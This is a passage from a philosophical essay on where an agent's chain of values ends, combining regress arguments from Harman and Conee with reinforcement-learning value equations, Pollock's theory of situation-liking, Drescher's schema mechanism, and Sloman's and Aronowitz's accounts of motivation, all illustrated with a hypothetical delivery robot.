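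This does not help Beardsley or Harman, because the chain still ends. The boy's act is valuable because floods are bad, or because they lead to suffering, which is bad in itself. The chain also ends for Hume's man, who exercises to avoid pain. So it can end in a state that the agent *disvalues* for itself.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −10 for a flat battery, which ends its run, and 0 for everything else. It is in the corridor with little charge left. If it carries on, its battery will be flat two steps later, so carrying on has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × (−10) = −8.1. If it goes to the dock and can stay charged from then on, the value is 0. Docking is better by 8.1, although the robot rates no state above zero.

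In a run that never ends, whether we describe the robot's stopping point as good or bad makes no difference to its choices. Suppose it loses 10 for every step with a flat battery. Adding 10 to all its rewards turns this into a gain of 10 for every step without a flat battery. With γ at 0.9, the change raises every value by 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, so the ranking of its options stays the same. Conee makes a similar remark about value in general, that moving the world up the scale by a given amount is equally creditable whether or not the world ends up above neutral.

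Some people will feel that a really useful thing must do more than prevent harm, and for them Conee defines the notion in the bottom row of the table. He takes an event's overall value and discounts whatever comes from preventing bad things, both in the event itself and in everything later in the causal chain. If the result is positive, the event is "positively worthwhile". A thing has instrumental value in the strict sense if it helps to cause something positively worthwhile.

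Could there be an endless series of events that are positively worthwhile only because of what they cause? Conee argues that there could not:

1. Imagine a world in which nothing is good in itself, and collect every positively worthwhile event in it that has a cause.
2. Anything useful in the strict sense gets its usefulness from events in this collection. So nothing can be more useful than the whole collection is valuable.
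3. An event in the collection can have positive value only by being good in itself or by causing something positively worthwhile. In this world, nothing is good in itself.
4. Anything positively worthwhile that these events cause is already in the collection. If we counted its value again as part of the value of its cause, we would be counting it twice.
5. So the whole collection has no positive value, and nothing in this world is useful in the strict sense.

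The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. If a spark is worth nothing in itself and its only valuable effect is a fire worth 10, then the spark and the fire together are worth 10, not 20. This way of counting is clearly right for a chain that ends.

This is less clear for an endless chain. We leave out the value of A because we will count B, then leave out the value of B because we will count C, and so on. Since we leave out every value we reach, the total is zero. A defender of Harman's series could object that this method only postpones the value and does not show that there was none to begin with. The equation for the value function shows exactly what the two sides disagree about.

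### A loop and a line with no rewards

Suppose that the robot charges, loads a parcel, hands it over, and goes back to charge, for ever. It values each of these states only for what comes next, so we set every reward to 0. The equation V(s) = R(s) + γV(s′) then becomes V(s) = γV(s′). With γ = 0.9:

V(charging) = 0.9 × V(loading)

V(loading) = 0.9 × V(handing over)

V(handing over) = 0.9 × V(charging)

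Substituting each line into the one before gives V(charging) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × V(charging), or 0.729 × V(charging). Only 0 equals 0.729 times itself, so all three states have a value of 0.

A program would usually approach the answer step by step. It starts with a guess for each state, and in each sweep it replaces every guess with 0.9 times the previous guess for the next state. If all three guesses start at 10, they fall to 9 after one sweep, about 3.5 after ten and about 0.05 after fifty. The robot's positive ratings along the way are left over from the original guesses, even though they seem to support each other, and further sweeps shrink them toward zero.

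The same result holds for any web of states, as long as every reward is zero and the values have some limit on their size. Let M be the size of the largest value, ignoring plus and minus signs. (If there are infinitely many states, M is the smallest limit that none of the values exceeds.) Every value is 0.9 times the value of the next state, or 0.9 times an average if there are several possible next states, so no value can be larger in size than 0.9 × M. This means M itself can't be larger than 0.9 × M, which is possible only if M is 0 and every value is therefore 0.

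Discounting is only part of the explanation. If γ is 1, the robot does not discount, and the equations require only that the three values be equal. They could all be 10, or all −3. Guesses that start out equal will never change, and guesses of 10, 5 and 0 will move round the loop for ever without settling. Every solution rates the three states equally, so the robot, like Taylor's practical people, has no reason to prefer one to another.

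A defender of the web might reply that values could combine in some other way. Suppose a workshop has a generator that runs a pump and a mill, which contribute equally to keeping the generator going. We might then decide that the generator is worth as much as the pump and the mill together, and that each of them is worth half as much as the generator. Values of 2 for the generator and 1 each for the pump and the mill satisfy these rules, so the generator ranks highest even though nothing in the web has value for its own sake.

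But values of −2, −1 and −1 satisfy the same rules, and they make the generator the worst thing in the workshop. The rules fix the proportions between the values but not whether to keep the workshop running or shut it down. The same is true of any web whose rules only multiply values by fixed numbers and add the results, because the equations still hold when every sign is reversed. Giving just one thing a value of its own, such as valuing the pump because people want to drink the water, would settle the question because we could no longer reverse every sign.

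Harman's series is a line and not a loop. Call its states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with no end, and set every reward to 0 again. There is now a solution other than zero:

V(sₙ) = c / γⁿ

where c is any number we like. To check it, multiply the value of the next state, c / γⁿ⁺¹, by γ, which gives c / γⁿ again. Each state has value only because the next one has, and the equation holds at every step. Harman was therefore right that such a series involves no contradiction.

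However, the values have to keep growing, because each state must be valued more than the last to make up for the discount. If c is 1 and γ is 0.9, the tenth state after the start has a value of about 2.9, the fiftieth about 194 and the hundredth about 37,600. If the agent's ratings have any upper limit, as they must in a real computer, the only solution left is to value every state at zero. Economists recognise the same pattern in one kind of price bubble, where an asset that never pays anything keeps its price only because each buyer expects to sell it for more.

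Without discounting, every state on the line can have the same value c. An agent at a fork between two endless lines might prefer the one with the larger c. But nothing on either line explains why its c is 5 rather than 3 or −5. If c is negative, each state is *undesirable* only because the next one is, and that series is just as consistent as Harman's.

We can now say where Conee and the defender of Harman's series disagree. If we apply the equation n times, starting from s₀, we get:

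V(s₀) = [ the discounted rewards of the first n states ] + γⁿ V(sₙ)

When every reward is zero, the part in brackets is zero, and the remaining part is γⁿ × c / γⁿ, which is c. So however far ahead we look, the whole value of the first state lies in the part of the line we have not reached. Conee's way of counting does not include this remainder, which is the only value in Harman's series.

Reinforcement learning defines value as a total of discounted rewards, which settles the issue in Conee's favour, because a total of zeros is zero. The growing numbers satisfy the equation, but they are not values in that sense. Someone who rejects the definition can keep Harman's series but would need to explain where the agent's numbers come from, since no state on the line supplies them.

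### Chains that never end

A chain can still go on for ever. Suppose that the robot repeats its loop endlessly, and we restore the reward of 10 for handing over a parcel. The handover is now worth 10 plus 0.729 times its own value, because the robot returns to the same point three steps later. This gives 10 / 0.271, or about 36.9. Loading is worth 0.9 times as much, about 33.2, and charging about 29.9.

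If the guesses all start at 10 as before, the estimate for the handover rises to about 30 after ten sweeps and 36.8 after fifty. The guesses would settle on the same three numbers if they started at 0 or 1,000, because the reward determines the values, including their signs.

There is no last state in this chain. Charging leads to loading, loading to a handover, and the handover to more charging. But each handover contributes 10 that does not depend on the rating of anything else. The robot could also receive a reward of 1 at every step, and then every state would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Each state would have 1 for its own sake and 9 for the sake of what follows, and the 9 would itself consist entirely of later rewards. (With γ at 1 the total would be infinite, so designers of systems that run indefinitely without discounting usually compare the average reward per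 step.)

The regress argument therefore allows an endless chain, as long as something in it has value, good or bad, that does not come from anything later in the chain. Aristotle's general could go from one campaign to the next forever, and his desires would not be empty if he liked the riding for its own sake.

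## Why would the chain stop at a state the agent senses?

The regress argument lets a designer end the delivery robot's chain at a delivered parcel as easily as at a battery reading. Pollock argues that the designer has much less choice if the agent has to work in the open world, where the designer can't foresee what it will meet. He noticed that researchers who write planning programs usually assume that the agent can attach values to states of affairs, but say little about where those values come from. His own answer starts from practical limits on what an agent can store and what its designer can build into it.

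### Values that add up

Economists often start from preferences, because people can tell which of two things they prefer but not by how many units. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each showed that if someone's preferences extend to certain gambles and obey some plausible rules, we can recover numerical values from them. So perhaps an agent could store a ranking of everything it might prefer, and calculate numbers from the ranking when it needed them.

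The ranking would be too long to store. Suppose that 30 yes-or-no features matter to an agent, which makes 60 conditions, such as "battery full" and "battery not full". A ranking gives only an order, so it might place a delivery above an uneventful minute, and an uneventful minute above a collision, without settling whether a delivery *with* a collision is better than an uneventful minute. Each combination therefore needs its own place, and 60 conditions have 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. (Pollock gives the figure as 8 × 10¹⁹, which is about 70 times too high.) He cites an estimate that a person's long-term memory holds only about 10⁹ bits. He also thinks that people have to deal with at least 150 such features, which would take 2³⁰⁰ entries, the same as the number of states that makes exhaustive planning infeasible.

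These totals include contradictory combinations, such as a battery that is both full and not full. Without those, each feature is present, absent or unmentioned, so the totals fall to 3³⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁴) and 3¹⁵⁰ (about 4 × 10⁷¹). The second total is still far too large for any computer to handle.

Storing a number for every combination would take just as much room. What saves space is that an agent can add numbers, which it can't do with places in a ranking. Pollock proposes that the agent store values for simple conditions only, and work out the rest with a default rule:

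V(P & Q) = V(P) + V(Q)

Anything missing from the store counts as 0. With 150 features, the agent now needs about 300 entries.

The rule has exceptions, such as Pollock's example of ice cream and a pickle. Suppose an agent values a bowl of vanilla ice cream at 5 and a dill pickle at −1. The rule adds these to get 4 for having both. If ice cream straight after a pickle is unpleasant, and the two together are worth −3, the agent stores −3 as a separate entry for the combination, which overrides the sum.

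When entries overlap, we have to subtract the value of what they share. Suppose that ice cream with chocolate sauce has its own entry of 7. Adding this to the −3 for ice cream with the pickle would count the ice cream twice, so we subtract its value of 5 once, which gives 7 + (−3) − 5 = −1 for ice cream with both. For features that vary by degree, the agent can store a formula instead of a number. For example, a formula can relate the value of an ice cream cone to its distance, so that a cone on the moon is worth much less than one in the hand.

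Pollock defends the default rule as ordinary reasoning about causes. If the robot has found that deliveries please customers, it can reasonably expect the same on a rainy day until something shows otherwise. The store can also hold many exceptions. Giving every pair of the 300 conditions its own entry would add only about 45,000 entries. The method fails only if the values of larger combinations usually can't be predicted from their parts.

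However, the storage argument only rules out a ranking that lists combinations one by one. A designer could list the robot's 150 features in order of priority and have the robot compare any two outcomes on the top feature first, moving down the list only to break ties. This method needs only 150 entries, and no numbers, to rank every possible combination. But if avoiding collisions came first, the robot would give up everything lower on the list to avoid one light bump. It also couldn't weigh a small chance of a bump against a large chance of a late parcel. An agent needs numbers mainly because it has to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability.

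None of this favours sensed states, because the stored numbers could instead be values for delivered parcels. Pollock himself says that, for artificial agents, it seems we could stop at this point, assigning some values and letting the agent calculate the others.

### Valuing what the agent has no concept of

To use a stored value, an agent must be able to represent the thing it values. To make an agent value democracy, we would have to give it the concept of democracy, which it could hardly have without knowing a good deal about the world. Pollock doubts that the concepts of "mother" and "father" would be much simpler.

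A designer could try to build in all the knowledge that these concepts require. Pollock thinks this is probably impractical and points to the difficulties of Cyc, a project that tried to build a model of the world for computers. Even if the designer succeeded, the agent could not function in a world that differed from its built-in model. The delivery robot might work well in one building with "delivered" defined as a barcode scanned at an office door. In a building with lockers and a receptionist who signs for everyone, that definition might never be met.

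An agent that works in many environments therefore has to learn most of its concepts, and it can't have values for them until it has learned them. Pollock concludes that its store of values must grow in response to what it learns. But he doesn't think the agent could discover what is valuable the way it discovers facts, because nobody has given a plausible account of how an agent could learn about "objective goods". So he thinks the agent must derive its stored values from values of a simpler kind.

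Pollock admits that without a general theory of concepts he can't prove the part of his argument about how much the agent would have to learn. Research on infants suggests that evolution built more into people than he assumed. *Building Minds* (2026), a survey of developmental psychology, describes a 1987 experiment in which Renée Baillargeon showed infants a screen that seemed to rotate through the space where a hidden box should have been. Infants as young as three and a half months looked longer at this than at a possible event, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that people are born with systems for representing objects, goal-directed actions, number, geometry and social partners. The evidence is open to dispute, since infants may look longer for simpler perceptual reasons.

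Pollock leaves some room for innate concepts. A field mouse may innately fear a hawk's shadow, because the concept of a simple shape can be built in, but it probably can't innately fear the hawk itself. He also thinks a designer could build in concepts of the agent itself and of others like it, because the agent's structure stays the same wherever it goes. He suggests that people's natural reactions to property and revenge may depend on such concepts.

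If an agent can start out with the concept of another agent trying to do something, its designer can give final value to the other agent's success. That success is not a reading on any of the first agent's sensors, even though the first agent needs sensors to find out about it. The concept argument is therefore a good reason to think a designer can't give final value to democracy at the start, but it doesn't limit the designer to sensed states such as hunger and battery levels.

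### The traveller who hated travelling

To find the simpler values, Pollock looks at how people correct their evaluations. For example, a woman has a strong desire to travel abroad. When she does, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and being surrounded by strangers speaking a foreign language frightens her. Her desire soon disappears, and we would think her irrational if it did not. The desire depended on what she expected travel to be like, so it was not where the chain of evaluations stopped.

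When she imagined her trips, she overlooked the cramped seats and the jet lag, and she wrongly expected to like the food. The mistake about food matters more for the argument, because someone might want to taste new food for its own sake. Pollock thinks we can still criticise such a desire by pointing out that the person won't like the food.

Desires also don't always follow what people expect to like. The smell of a garlicky dish can make people crave it even when they know it won't taste as good as it smells and will upset their stomach. Pollock always enjoys skiing, but for some reason this doesn't make him want to go. He counts both cases as failures of rationality.

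Pollock argues that liking a kind of thing, such as Greek food, can be mistaken too, which is a reason to doubt that people's evaluations stop there. He calls this attitude "feature-liking". Suppose that the traveller goes abroad for years without noticing that she never enjoys it, and keeps telling people that she really likes foreign travel. In one sense she does like it, since that is her attitude to travel. But her attitude works much like a false prediction that she will enjoy her trips.

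It is corrected by how much she likes her situation while she is in it. Pollock thinks this situation-liking is the final standard for people's evaluations. It is a feeling without a particular object. He may like his situation less in the dentist's chair than he will tomorrow, although tomorrow he will still believe that he lives in a world where he had the filling. He compares the feeling to being depressed without being depressed about anything. It isn't quite the same as happiness or enjoyment, and seems to be a mixture of all positive human feelings. He thinks it is best defined by its role in evaluation.

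Situation-liking also avoids the problem about concepts. Hunger, thirst, tiredness and pain can change how much someone likes their situation without the person forming any beliefs. A baby needs no concept of food to dislike being hungry. Beliefs can then come to have the same effect through conditioning. For example, if a child's father always makes dinner when he gets home, the belief that he is home may start to make the child like the situation more before any food appears. Pollock calls conditioning a crude mechanism, but can't see how else value could spread to beliefs from states that involve no concepts. The value of an idea as abstract as democracy would have to trace back to the body through a long chain of causes.

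The traveller's case is good evidence that her evaluation of travel rests on how much she likes her situation, but it is weaker evidence about evaluations in general, because most people travel for pleasure. Suppose a man visits his sick father every week and knows that he has never enjoyed a visit. Few of us would call him irrational for going. Pollock could reply that the man would feel even worse if he stayed at home. But he would feel worse because he cares about his father, so the caring seems to come before the feeling. Hume made the same point about fame when he argued that praise delights only people who already want it.

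### Turning liking into value

Pollock treats situation-liking as the *rate* at which a situation produces value, in the way that speed is the rate at which a car covers distance. The value of a possible course of events is the total liking over its whole length:

value of a scenario = ∫ L(t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here L(t) is how much the agent likes its situation at time t, t₀ is when it acts, and t₁ is when it stops functioning. An action can lead to many scenarios, so its expected value is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

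Liking plays the same role here as reward does in reinforcement learning, except that Pollock sees no reason to discount it for delay. The probabilities of the scenarios already account for the chance that an agent won't survive to enjoy a later benefit.

No agent could imagine the rest of its life in full, so Pollock has the agent work out only the difference that a plan would make. When a hungry person thinks about making a sandwich, they consider the slight effort of going to the kitchen, the small cost of making it, the pleasure of eating it and the relief of their hunger. They ignore everything else that will be going on in the world.

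Suppose we give the delivery robot an internal number for how much it likes its current state. Compared with staying where it is, driving to the dock lowers this number by 1 for five minutes, and a charged battery then raises it by 2 for an hour. Added up minute by minute, the trip is worth −5 + 120 = 115. If there is a 20 percent chance that the charger is broken, in which case the robot gets only the −5, the expected value is 0.8 × 115 + 0.2 × (−5) = 91.

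The robot can store this 91 as the value of going to the dock, and update it as it learns more. In Pollock's theory, every entry in the agent's store is an estimate of this kind. Each records the total liking that a feature tends to cause, so it derives from something more basic.

Pollock argues that the theory can apply to people even though they can't read off a number for how much they like their situation. People handle many other quantities without numbers. They can judge that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and can draw a shape whose area is roughly the average of three irregular ones. He suggests that they combine likings and probabilities with similar quick estimates. Robots don't have this problem, since a designer can let the robot's program read the number.

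Learning is a more serious difficulty, because a robot would start out knowing almost nothing about what raises or lowers its liking. A child quickly learns not to put a finger in a candle flame, but without adults would not live long enough to learn much else. Pollock expects artificial agents to need similar protection and teaching.

The integral also ends when the agent does. Suppose the company is about to scrap the robot, and the robot could spend its last minute sending its maps to its replacement. The replacement would benefit only after the integral had ended, so that benefit wouldn't count. The robot would have a reason to send the maps only if it liked its situation better while sending them. A designer who wanted the robot to care about its replacement would have to build in that preference beforehand.

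### Where learning starts and where the chain stops

In Pollock's theory, the agent's learning begins with one kind of sensed state, bodily states such as hunger, and its evaluations end with another, situation-liking. The concept argument supports only the claim about learning, because it shows only that an agent needs something to learn from before it has many concepts. Evaluations need not end with what the agent first learned from, just as children often learn to count on their fingers without their later knowledge of numbers being about fingers.

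By Pollock's own account, evaluations can become independent of the bodily states they came from. After conditioning, a belief can directly change how much someone likes their situation. For example, a woman's attachment to democracy might go back, through a long series of associations, to the comforts of her childhood. When she hears of a coup, she likes her situation less, and a guarantee that the new regime will keep her well fed does not cheer her up. She doesn't value democracy for the sake of being fed, though hunger may help explain how she came to value it.

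The chain could still stop at situation-liking itself, depending on how we build the agent. Imagine two robots with the same internal number for liking, which goes up with each delivery. The first robot predicts the number under each plan and picks the plan with the highest total. It treats deliveries as a means of raising the number, so its chain stops at an internal reading. The second robot predicts which parcels will arrive under each plan and scores those deliveries with the formula that produces the number. Its chain stops at the delivered parcels, and "liking" is just the name of the score.

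The two robots would behave alike as long as only deliveries could change the number. Pollock mostly has the number-aiming design in mind, since he says that agents adopt plans because they expect them to increase their situation-liking. His correction for liking that depends on false beliefs brings him somewhat closer to the other design. But both designs need only a small store of numbers, and both could learn new concepts and acquire values for them by conditioning. The arguments about storage and concepts therefore give a designer no reason to prefer the robot whose chain stops at a sensed state, and the only case that favours it, the traveller's, is about people.

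The choice affects what the robot cares about. *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, by the philosopher David Hitchcock, examines the model of practical reasoning in OSCAR, Pollock's computer architecture for a rational agent. Hitchcock considers it better than models built only from beliefs, desires and intentions, but criticises it as solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. The charge of egoism fits the robot that aims at its own number, because however considerate it was, it would care about its customers only for their effect on its liking. The charge doesn't fit a robot that scores deliveries or how well its customers are doing. Pollock left open how the more complex social side of human motivation could grow out of mechanisms as crude as hunger and conditioning.

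### Drescher's three kinds of value

One earlier research program shows in some detail how an agent might build concepts out of sensor readings and then give them value. *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (Drescher, 1980) proposed a "schema mechanism" based on Jean Piaget's account of how infants learn in their first two years. The mechanism was meant to learn from scratch and to make up new concepts when its existing ones were inadequate. Drescher's doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), presented a working version, and MIT Press published it as a book in 1991.

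The program described in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) controls a simulated robot with one hand and a movable gaze, in a world of seven by seven squares. It has ten actions, such as moving the hand left or closing it, and about 140 sensor items that are either on or off. At the start, it has no information about which actions affect which items.

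It learns "schemas", predictions that a certain action will have a certain result in a certain context. For example, it first finds that closing the hand leads to holding something more often than other actions do. It then finds that this works much more reliably when something is already touching the fingers, and makes a new schema with that condition added.

The program can also form a concept that none of its sensors reports. An object in its world moves round four positions, staying in each for a long time. If the robot looks at one position, it sees the object only about a quarter of the time, so the schema that predicts seeing it there is unreliable. But once the prediction has come true, it usually keeps coming true for a while. When the program finds this pattern, it creates an on-or-off item that stands for whatever makes the prediction succeed. We would call that condition "the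 object is there", and the item can stay on while the robot looks elsewhere.

This is a small version of what Pollock says an agent in the open world must do. It also raises his problem about value, because a designer can't attach a value to an item that the program hasn't created yet. Drescher dealt with this by distinguishing three kinds of value. In the case of the delivery robot, they might look like this:

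| Kind of value | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | The designer builds it in | A charged battery |
| Instrumental | The state is a step towards a goal that the agent is now pursuing | An open door on the way to the dock, while the robot is heading there |
| Delegated | The state generally puts valuable things within reach | Being near the dock, at any time of day |

("Instrumental" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since delegated value is also instrumental in the ordinary sense.)

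*An Embodied Mechanism for Autonomous Action Selection and Dynamic Motivation* (Mccauley, 2005) extends Drescher's design and explains how a program could calculate delegated value. For each state it has learned to treat as a possible goal, the program tracks how desirable its best option is when the state holds and when it doesn't. The delegated value depends on the difference. If a robot's best option has a desirability of 8 near the dock and 3 elsewhere, the difference is 5, so being near the dock is worth seeking. If the difference were negative, the robot would learn to avoid the place.

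Delegated value can last a long time, but it isn't final value, because the difference would shrink towards 0 if somebody disconnected the charger. Pollock's stored values aren't final either, because they should change when the agent learns that a feature no longer causes liking.

In Pollock's theory, every derived value ultimately derives from one overall liking. In Mccauley's version of the schema mechanism, by contrast, the designer gives each primitive goal its own value, and a drive such as hunger influences the agent directly. Such an agent can learn new concepts and derive values for them without any general feeling about its situation. It needs a common scale to weigh hunger against danger, but the scale is not something else it values. A designer who accepts Pollock's points about storage and concepts could therefore still end the chain at several points instead of one.

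There is less evidence for Drescher's scheme of value than for his account of learning. Ramstad notes that neither the thesis nor the book analyses how well the program reached states of high value. The results they report are the schemas and concepts the program built.

### Learning the concepts first

Ramstad rebuilt the schema mechanism from Drescher's published descriptions to check that the results did not depend on details of the original program. The new version had no values and chose one of the ten actions at random at each step. It still reproduced Drescher's main findings about what the program learns.

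This is awkward for Pollock's concept argument. He considers an agent whose stored values are either built in by the designer at the start or derived by the agent as it learns. With a program like Ramstad's, the agent could instead learn its concepts first, without valuing anything, and the designer could add the values afterwards. People can easily read the schemas, so a designer could in principle wait until the program had an item for "the object is there" and then give that item a value of 10. The program would have built the concept from sensor readings, but the item's value would not derive from the value of any reading.

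Pretrained AI systems follow the same order on a much larger scale. The developers of a large language model first train it to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. This training scores the model on how well it predicts the text, whether the text praises democracy or attacks it. By the end, the model can tell a free election from a staged one and explain the difference. The developers train it to behave in particular ways only after this. Nobody had to write out its knowledge by hand, as the Cyc project tried to do, and the knowledge isn't limited to one narrow environment. Pretraining therefore avoids the concept argument as Pollock states it, unless we insist that the model has no real concept of democracy. Even then, the model can represent democracy well enough to tell which plans would promote it, which is all the argument requires.

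A designer may also be able to attach a value to something before the agent fully understands it. *Building Minds* describes the psychologist Susan Carey's account of how children learn about numbers. They first learn to recite "one, two, three" as a list, with little idea of what the words mean, and work out the meanings over about two years. An agent could have a similar placeholder for democracy, with a value already attached, and fill in the meaning later. The designer would then be relying on the agent to learn the right meaning.

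Even when an agent already has the right concept, its designer has to attach the value to it. This would be simple in a program like Ramstad's, whose items people can read, but a language model has no labelled entry for democracy. Developers could train the model on examples that people have rated, but the same examples may fit several concepts. A model trained to favour democratic outcomes might instead come to favour whatever the raters tend to describe approvingly.

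Concepts can also change after the designer has attached a value. Suppose the delivery robot has a value of 10 for "parcel delivered", and later learns to distinguish parcels left outside a door from parcels handed to a person. An agent of Pollock's kind can find out which should inherit the 10 by seeing which leads to more liking, but a robot whose chain stops at "delivered" has no way to decide unless it has some other value to judge by.

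This is a better reason than the concept argument for giving an agent a simpler source of value, because it applies even to an agent that learned all its concepts in advance. But the source doesn't have to be the agent's liking of its own situation. The robot could ask customers which kind of delivery they want. It would need a microphone or keypad to get their answer, but it would then value parcels being in people's hands.

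## Can an agent's motives start from something that is not a valued state?

Every design so far ends the chain at a state that the agent values, whether that is a battery reading, its own liking or a parcel in somebody's hands. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, thought that motives could begin without one. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) opposes the common assumption that an agent must expect some kind of reward from whatever it pursues. He describes a minimal agent that works like this:

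1. A perceptual mechanism records the processes that the agent sees, and copies the records into a store of beliefs.
2. Another mechanism copies some of these records into a store of desires.
3. A selection mechanism picks one of the desires as the current goal.
4. A planner works out how to bring the goal about, and the agent carries out the plan.

Suppose a robot of this kind sees a child put one cup on top of another. A record of this goes into its beliefs, and later a copy goes into its desires. When the selection mechanism picks that desire, the robot finds two cups and stacks them. It never predicts that stacking cups will do it any good, and it gets no reward when it finishes. It still acts because the copying has given the planner a goal.

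Sloman uses evolution to explain why such agents might exist. A young animal that tries to recreate what it sees will learn a lot about how things move and fit together, and some of this will be useful later. Its ancestors may have survived because they had the same mechanism, but the animal doesn't need to know that. Sloman calls this motivation "architecture-based" because it comes from how the agent is built, not from a reward it expects.

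The regress argument about evaluation chains starts from an agent that rates some states as good or bad, so it doesn't apply to Sloman's agent if that agent rates nothing. The argument about goal chains does apply, since the robot reaches for a cup in order to stack it, and the chain stops at the stacked cups. Aristotle concludes that people pursue the last goal "for its own sake", which can mean either that they pursue it for the sake of nothing further or that they value it in itself. The robot stacks cups for the sake of nothing further, but it doesn't follow that it rates stacked cups above unstacked ones.

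Without ratings, Sloman's agent can't tell a good plan from a poor one that reaches the same goal, so if it wanted ice cream, it would eat Pollock's dill pickle to get it.

### Hunger in a simulated world

Some years earlier, Sloman and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz had experimented with even simpler agents. In *Affect and Agent Control* (2001), they simulated a flat surface, about 800 units on each side, where food appears at random places and vanishes after a while. It also contains objects that kill any agent they touch, and half of these objects move. Agents also die if they run out of energy or collide with one another. Once they have lived for 250 updates of the simulation, they can produce offspring, which uses up some of their energy.

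Every agent steers by adding up two influences:

direction of movement = g × S + h × F

Here S combines the directions and distances of nearby dangers, F does the same for food, and g and h set how strongly each counts. In the simple agents, h is fixed, so food always attracts them. The other agents have an extra component, which Scheutz and Sloman call "hunger", that changes h according to an internal energy sensor. Food attracts these agents when their energy is low, and otherwise they tend to avoid it.

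They placed five agents of one kind in each environment, ran the simulation for 10,000 updates, and repeated this 10 times. They then did the same with five agents of each kind together. These are some of the average numbers of survivors, which can exceed the starting numbers because the agents reproduce:

| Dangers (static + moving) | Simple agents, alone | Hunger agents, alone | Simple agents, mixed | Hunger agents, mixed |
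|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 20 + 20 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| 40 + 40 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

In the harshest setting, an average of 0.2 simple agents survived, or two in total across ten runs. The standard deviation of 0.63 implies that both survived in the same run, so the simple agents died out in the other nine.

When Scheutz and Sloman removed reproduction and counted survivors or measured lifespans, the simple agents almost always did slightly better, even though they use less information. Hunger helps in the main experiment because well-fed agents drift away from food and spread out, so their offspring don't have to compete with a crowd as soon as they appear. The advantage also shrinks when food is scarce, because waiting until hungry to seek food is then a bad idea.

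Hunger could also evolve. In another experiment, the simulation started with five simple agents, and each of their offspring had a 25 percent chance of getting the extra component, with a random strength. No simple agents remained at the end of any run. In the surviving hunger agents, the link on average made food more attractive when energy was low.

### Is the energy level valued or only used?

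The hunger agents' behaviour clearly seems to start from a sensed state, but do they value having plenty of energy? Scheutz and Sloman call a state belief-like if the agent tends to change it to fit the world when the two don't match, and desire-like if the agent tends to change the world instead. On their account, an energy reading by itself is belief-like, but it contributes to something desire-like when the agent uses it to start or adjust behaviour. For example, the agent might measure how far its energy is below a target and become more attracted to food as the gap grows.

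This distinction is useful, but being "desire-like" falls short of valuing. The agents use their energy level without valuing it. The program uses the energy reading only to set how strongly food attracts them, and nothing in it compares having more energy with having less. Suppose we changed the simulation so that a patch of warm floor restored energy and food no longer did. A hungry agent would keep going to the food until it starved, and would cross the warm floor only by accident. That behavior alone would prove little, because an agent can value something without being able to work out how to get it.

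The agents also do not value the benefit that makes hunger useful. Scheutz and Sloman describe survival and procreation as "implicit" goals of all their agents, but no agent represents its offspring or how much room they will have.

The same distinction matters for the delivery robot. A designer could write a rule that makes "be at the dock" the robot's goal whenever its battery falls below 30 percent. Or the designer could reward the robot for every step with a battery reading above 80 percent and let it learn what keeps the reading high. Normally, both versions would drive to the dock when their batteries ran low. If somebody installed a wireless charger in the kitchen and disconnected the dock, the rewarded robot could learn to go to the kitchen, while the robot with the rule would keep going to the dock. Only the rewarded robot is a candidate for valuing a sensed state, because in the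 other robot the sensed state just triggers the goal.

### Values in the way an agent divides up the world

A complete list of an agent's ratings may leave out some of what it values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that people's values also lie in their "state spaces", the sets of options and outcomes they distinguish when they plan.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. Yet she still asks "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still treats the day as starting at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not spicy?" instead, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and that, in one sense, she still holds some of her old values.

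Someone could reply that Masha's habits merely reflect values that she holds or used to hold. Aronowitz accepts a reply of this kind for some artificial agents. Imagine that we are designing a robot to escape from hedge mazes, and have already fixed its rewards. We can then choose its state space by a formula:

value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

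Suppose a detailed three-dimensional model gives plans worth 10 and a floor plan gives plans worth 9. If we subtract 4 for the effort of using the model and 1 for the effort of using the floor plan, we should choose the floor plan, which leaves 8 rather than 6. A robot that trimmed the hedges would also need to represent their height. An observer could guess each robot's job from its state space, but only because we derived the state space from the rewards.

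People's state spaces have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which fits French's use of a new verb for each stretch of a journey. Past commitments like Masha's are probably another source, although Aronowitz knows of no experiment that tests this directly. She argues that these divisions are part of what people value, since current rewards don't produce them and can't be used to predict them.

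Aronowitz also thinks this gives us more ways to correct people. Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds, but when he buys windows he compares only single and double panes. He knows that a visible coating matters more to birds, but doesn't think to sort the windows by coating. If only his ratings count as values, his mistake is in how he sorts windows. Aronowitz thinks Hamza could also resolve the conflict by caring less about birds.

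That seems right about caring, which involves noticing what bears on the thing one cares about. But a state space can't end an evaluation chain by itself. If Masha had no ratings at all, dividing lunch into meat and dairy would leave her indifferent between them. The division affects which options she compares, but her preference for one has to come from something else.

Aronowitz restricts her claim to agents with limited computing power, and it doesn't cover artificial agents like the maze robot. It might cover a robot that learned its concepts before its designer gave it any rewards, since those concepts wouldn't come from the rewards. If such a robot distinguished early deliveries from late ones, but not a parcel in someone's hands from one left in the rain, it would ignore the rain when planning, whatever its designer wanted.

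### When motives conflict

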